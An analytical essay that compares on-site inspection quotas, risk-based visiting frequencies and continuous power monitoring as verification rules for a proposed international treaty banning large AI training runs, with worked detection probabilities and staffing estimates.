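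The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building AI far more capable than humans, has published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require continuous on-site verification of every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each member would also have to accept up to 20 challenge inspections a year. The notes to the draft cite the Chemical Weapons Convention as the model for these inspections but do not explain the choice of 20.

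The low training limit explains why the draft relies on continuous verification. Under the earlier efficiency assumptions, Colossus 2 could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 34 minutes, too quickly for any schedule of visits to catch the training run in progress. If the limit were a hundred times higher, a site with 50,000 H100s would need more than two months to reach it, so visits might catch a run there, but still not at the largest sites.

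Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, looked for guidance in an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4% of the time and bilateral treaties 4.9% of the time. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of countries that inspected each other. The researchers conclude that an AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous monitoring, with on-site inspections as a backstop. They also give no frequency for these inspections.

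The percentages are consistent with 18 of 38 multilateral mechanisms and three of 61 bilateral ones, so the comparison rests on small numbers. It also reflects what negotiators wrote into treaties, which may differ from what worked. The IAEA can monitor stored spent fuel with a camera because the fuel is supposed to stay still. A data center is meant to run all day, so a monitor there has to distinguish lawful from unlawful work.

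### A country with 40 sites

Suppose a country declares 40 data centers, of which five are large, ten medium and 25 small. Somebody uses one of the large sites for a banned run that lasts 90 days. If inspectors make n visits a year, spread evenly, and pick one of N sites at random each time, the chance that at least one visit reaches the site during the run is

1 − (1 − 1/N)^(n × 90/365).

With 18 visits a year, about 4.4 fall within the 90 days. The table compares four invented rules, first for this country and then for one with twice as many sites of each size.

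| Rule | Visits a year, 40 sites | Chance of a visit during the run | Visits a year, 80 sites | Chance of a visit during the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 visits, drawn from all sites | 18 | 11% | 18 | 5% |
| 15% of sites, drawn from all sites | 6 | 4% | 12 | 4% |
| 18 visits, drawn from large sites only | 18 | 63% | 18 | 37% |
| Large sites at least monthly, medium quarterly, small yearly | 125 | Certain | 250 | Certain |

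Of the three approaches, a CFE-style 15% quota suits AI data centers least. It suited a treaty in which a dangerous violation would probably involve many military units, but one large data center could be enough to violate an AI agreement. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which deals with audits of data, likewise finds that random audits are weak at detecting a handful of bad items.

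These figures are chances of a visit, not of detection. If each visit to the right site has a 50% chance of exposing the run, the 63% figure for visits to large sites becomes a 37% chance of detection. Under the frequency rule, the site receives about three visits in 90 days, which gives about an 88% chance of detection. If inspectors can only count chips, the chance of detection is zero in every case in the table.

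### The case for a national quota

A quota is a single number that both governments can explain at home. It applies equally to each side and limits cost and intrusion in advance. If every visit takes six inspectors three days, a quota of 18 visits a year limits inspections to 324 person-days.

The inspectors' freedom to choose sites matters more than the quota's simplicity. They can favor large sites, whereas drawing sites with equal probability would waste most of the quota on small ones. Suppose a large site has 400,000 chips, a medium one 50,000 and a small one 5,000. If inspectors weight the draw by the number of chips, 18 visits have a 52% chance of reaching a particular large site during the 90-day run. A medium site still has an 8% chance of a visit and a small one about 1%, so a violator could not rule out a visit at any site. Inspectors could also visit a site after a whistleblower's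 tip or an unusual satellite image, which a fixed timetable would not allow.

A fixed annual quota becomes less useful as the number of sites grows, and weighting the random selection of sites does little to help at small and medium ones. Negotiators could raise the quota every year, but the host would have a reason to delay each round of talks, because the old quota would cover a shrinking share of its industry until a new one was agreed.

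### The case for a visiting frequency

Under a frequency rule with monthly visits, a country that builds a sixth large site accepts 12 more visits a year without another negotiation. The rule also concentrates visits where a violation could do the most damage, and inspectors can visit without anyone alleging a violation. Operators might also prefer it, because routine visits carry no suspicion, while an unexpected visit under a small quota could start rumours about the company.

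The example requires 125 visits, about seven times as many as under the flat quota. More than half, 65, go to medium and small sites. Governments could cut those visits to save money, but a violator would then know which sites to use. If all inspectors go to large sites, a run at a medium site has no chance of being inspected.

Negotiators could base the interval between inspections on how long a violation takes, as the IAEA does. Inspectors visiting quarterly would arrive around the end of the 88-day training run on 50,000 H100s, while monthly visits would leave time to respond. Monthly visits would usually miss the nine-day run on 500,000 H100s.

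### The case for continuous monitoring

In the nine-day case, the 18 visits drawn from all sites have about a 1% chance of reaching the site during the run. Drawing them from the large sites raises the chance to 9%. To be sure of arriving before the run ends, inspectors would need to visit each large site about once a week, or 260 visits a year for five sites, and even then they might have only a day or two to react. Continuous monitoring avoids the gaps between visits.

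A continuous monitor might detect AI training from a data center's power use. In tests described in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a simple rule flagged 95% of training runs within three hours and all within six, but it also flagged other work that imitates training.

Continuous monitoring also alerts inspectors when it stops. They know within minutes if a country disconnects a meter, whereas by the time it refuses a monthly visit, they may have learned nothing about the site for 30 days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires owners to power off their chips whenever the treaty's technical body cannot get enough assurance about how the chips are used, and inspectors or other approved methods confirm that they stay off. Russia lost no missiles for refusing inspection under New START, but under the draft a data center that blocked its monitors would have to stop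 operating, at least until its government decided to break the treaty openly.

A monitor's chance of detecting a banned run grows more slowly over time than its daily detection rate suggests, because a disguise that gets past the monitor on the first day will probably get past it on the ninetieth. A 5% daily chance would add up to 99% over 90 days only if the days were independent. Visiting inspectors, who check the seals and compare the logs with the hardware, look for different mistakes, which is the best reason to keep visits even where the monitors seem reliable.

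The equipment for continuous monitoring is also unfinished. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Ansari reports that Brundage and colleagues, who proposed four levels of assurance for AI audits, consider the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Those levels include short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring against active deception. Ansari rates only on-site inspection as ready to use now, and describes it as labour-intensive. In the first years of a treaty, continuous monitoring would therefore mostly mean inspectors living near the site, as Americans did at Votkinsk.

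Continuous monitoring would also produce false alarms. If a monitor at each of the 40 sites wrongly reported training on 1% of days, there would be 146 false alarms a year, more than the 125 visits under the frequency rule. To keep false alarms within MIRI's limit of 20 challenge inspections, each monitor could be wrong no more than once every 730 days. A violator could also trigger alarms on purpose with harmless work until the inspectors stopped responding. Inspectors would need to settle most alarms by asking for records, and visit only when the records do not explain the alarm.

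### Runs timed to fit between visits

A host can easily evade a fixed monthly visit. If inspectors come on the first of every month, the host can start a nine-day run on the second. Choosing a random date within each month helps less than it seems to, because the host can start the run after the inspectors leave. In a 30-day month, there is a 70% chance that the visit falls on or before the 21st, which leaves the host at least nine days before the next possible visit.

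Inspectors could instead give every day the same 1-in-30 chance of a visit, regardless of when they last came. The average remains one visit a month, but the host never knows when it is safe from a visit. A nine-day run has a 26% chance of being visited, whenever it starts. For a 90-day run, the chance drops from 100% to 95%, since a long gap between visits can now occur. A treaty could keep at least one visit in every calendar month and add a few fully random ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) similarly recommends that inspections often be short-notice and randomly timed, with random sampling during the visit.

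Quotas have a different timing problem. After the eighteenth visit, the host knows it will not be inspected again until the new year. Inspectors can save a few visits for December, as von Stengel's model suggests, but that leaves fewer for the spring. Under a minimum frequency, inspectors do not run out of visits.

### Splitting a run among smaller sites

A violator could also divide the work to stay in a lower size class. Suppose it spreads the 90-day run over ten of the 25 small sites, each of which receives one visit a year on a random date. The chance that inspectors reach at least one of the ten during the run is about 94%, so yearly visits to small sites are more useful than they first appear. Inspectors would see only a tenth of the run at each site, though, and if they found 5,000 chips training a model, they might not realise that nine other sites were working on the same one.

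Scher and Thiergart think this kind of evasion is likely under a ban, because a government that wants to hide a run has more reason to distribute it than a company training openly. They mention sites with about 5,000 chips and conclude that inspectors may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. A frequency rule would then require many more visits, while a quota would still allow 18 visits, spread over a longer list of sites.

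One way to avoid this is to limit the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. Such a group could still answer users' questions, which requires sending only text, but it could not efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed for training. Inspectors could check the cables during an ordinary visit and leave a camera or seal to show whether anyone changed them.

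The draft by Scher and colleagues instead changes what counts as a site. It treats chips as one cluster if they share a location, have a combined connection faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work on a task together. It forbids owners to break up clusters or move chips among sites to avoid monitoring. If a country has chips in too many places to monitor, the technical body can require it to consolidate them. A frequency rule fits the number of inspections to the number of sites, whereas this draft limits the number of sites to what inspectors can monitor. Consolidation would be expensive for companies that need computers near their customers, and the owner of a small cluster might have to move the hardware and use it remotely.

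### Countries with different numbers of sites

Suppose the country with 40 sites signs a treaty with a neighbour that has ten: one large, three medium and six small. If each country has a flat quota of 18 inspections, drawn from all sites, a 90-day run at the neighbour's large site has a 37% chance of a visit, compared with 11% in the 40-site country. The INF Treaty and New START had the same imbalance. Under the frequency rule, each large site gets the same coverage, but the 40-site country accepts 125 inspections and conducts only 30.

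The bigger country's government might find it hard to defend 125 inspections in exchange for 30 in parliament, even though the difference reflects how many data centers each side has. It could reply that a country with four times as many sites has more places to cheat, and that all of its neighbour's sites are open to the same scrutiny. Continuous monitoring makes the imbalance less visible because nobody counts meter readings, but the bigger country would still have foreign equipment in four times as many buildings.

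In a treaty with two members, nobody has to negotiate over who inspects whom, but challenge inspections are harder to design. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the decision to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and acts by consensus. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection of its own sites, so the limit of 20 would hardly matter to them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote against it. If a council of two used that rule, the accuser's own vote would always be enough to let the inspection proceed, and a numerical limit would be the host's main protection.

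For a treaty with many members, Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new international inspectorate. They argue that hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate and that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. They would also let unusual computing activity trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. The need for such an accusation has kept challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention unused. With automatic triggers, however, false alarms would be a diplomatic problem as well as a technical one.

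The researchers also found that all ten clauses in their data that protect national technical means from interference were in bilateral treaties, and they suggest that such a clause would be novel in a multilateral AI treaty. However, the notes by Scher and colleagues cite similar language in the multilateral nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, so this finding may depend on how the database classifies clauses. Individual countries would still control their own satellites and other intelligence, and members without them would depend on the inspectorate much more than the United States or China would.

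### Trade secrets and the supply of inspectors

Companies may object more to what inspectors see than to how often they come. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to confirm that no unauthorised training is taking place, but not enough to see the exact tasks. A quota caps the number of visits, which reassures a company that doubts these limits on access will hold. A continuous monitoring device might reveal less each day than an inspector would, but it records all the time, and a year of power readings could show a competitor when a company starts and finishes its training runs.

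Scher and colleagues deal with this partly by treating sites differently. Sensitive facilities, such as military data centers, could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, though they concede that other members might see different rules as unfair. Their draft would also require a company planning any run above 10²² operations to give the technical body its code and supervised access to its data, and to obtain written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These requirements are much more intrusive than an increase from 18 to 125 visits.

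The supply of inspectors limits the frequency rule more than it limits the quota. At 18 person-days a visit, the frequency rule's 125 visits take 2,250 person-days. If each inspector spends 100 days a year on site, an invented figure, the 40-site country needs about 23 inspectors, compared with four for the quota. Keeping one inspector at each of the five large sites around the clock takes 5,475 person-days, or about 55 people. Cameras and meters would reduce that number, which is a strong reason to develop them.

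Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that recruitment will be difficult. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years. Higher pay would be affordable. Paying 23 inspectors $3 million each would cost $69 million a year, while 500,000 chips at a single site would cost about $15.6 billion at MIRI's 2025 price for H100s. It may be harder to persuade an international organisation to pay a few engineers many times what it pays its director.

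Technicians can do most of the inspection work, such as checking serial numbers, seals and cables. Specialists must examine training records and decide whether an odd result is a mistake or a deception, but they could support several teams from one office. This works best when inspectors can choose their dates, since a fixed timetable would require specialists at many sites at once.

### Combining the rules

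None of the three rules has to cover every site. A treaty could set a minimum frequency for large sites, draw visits to the others at random, and keep a separate allowance for challenge inspections. With L large sites, R other declared sites and C challenge inspections, one possible yearly maximum is

V = 12L + 0.4R + C.

The 12, the 0.4 and a value of six for C are all illustrative. The country with 40 sites would accept 60 visits to large sites, 14 to the other 35, and up to six challenge inspections, for a total of at most 80. If it doubled to 80 sites, the maximum would rise to 154 (120 + 28 + 6) without new talks.

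The saving comes from the medium and small sites, where 14 visits replace 65. If a medium site is three times as likely as a small one to be picked in each draw, a given medium site has about an 18% chance of a visit during a 90-day run, and a given small site about 6%. These low chances are easier to accept if a banned run would need several medium sites, because inspectors would have about a 67% chance of visiting at least one of five. If a single medium site could complete the run, that site should probably count as large.

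The classes therefore have to change with the technology. If the boundary stays at a fixed number of chips, ordinary growth will turn medium sites into large ones. Ten reclassified sites would add 120 monthly visits a year and remove only four random ones. Some of that increase is justified because the sites have become more dangerous, but a host that fears an unlimited increase could ask for a ceiling. A limit of 20 random visits a year, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention, would reduce the yearly rate at the other sites from 40% to about 29% if the country doubled its number of sites. A similar ceiling on visits to large sites would do far more harm, because it would remove the guarantee that each is visited every month.

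Recalculating L and R once a year would be too slow, because the capacity of the largest site can more than triple in that time. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires members to update their chip registers at least every 90 days. Each update could automatically reset L and R, and a new large site could receive its first visit within a month.

With a separate challenge allowance, inspectors would not have to give up a routine visit to follow a lead, as they had to under the CFE Treaty. The host would still have a firm limit. Visits to explain an alarm could count against the six only if the host's records settle the question. Otherwise, a host could use up the allowance by setting off alarms and withholding the records.

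As monitoring equipment improves, it could replace some of the monthly visits. If reliable monitors reduced the minimum at large sites from 12 visits a year to four, mainly to check the equipment, the total for the 40-site country would fall from 80 to 40. The treaty should make this reduction conditional. If a monitor failed and the operator did not restore it within a set time, monthly visits would resume at that site without a vote, or the chips would have to shut down. If governments could not agree on whether the monitors were good enough, they would continue the monthly visits.

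A treaty in which members inspect each other also needs a rule for dividing the random visits, and a default for when members cannot agree. Visits to large sites should not be part of that negotiation. For the random visits, every undisputed request could take effect, and countries with competing requests to inspect the same host could take turns in an order chosen by lot. If five countries asked for six, five, four, three and two of the 14 random visits, each would receive one per round until it had all it asked for or the visits ran out. The country that asked for two would get two, and the others would get three each. A host could object to one of the applicants, as Georgia did under Open Skies, but the other visits would go ahead. If a member left the treaty, its requests would lapse and the next applicant would take its turn.

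An international inspectorate sends its own teams, so it would not need this procedure. Its members could still reduce the number of visits by refusing to pay for them, and the OPCW's experience suggests that they would. The default should therefore cover funding too. If members failed to agree on a budget, they could owe the previous year's contributions, adjusted for the new value of V. A country with more data centers could then not keep its old level of inspection by blocking the budget.
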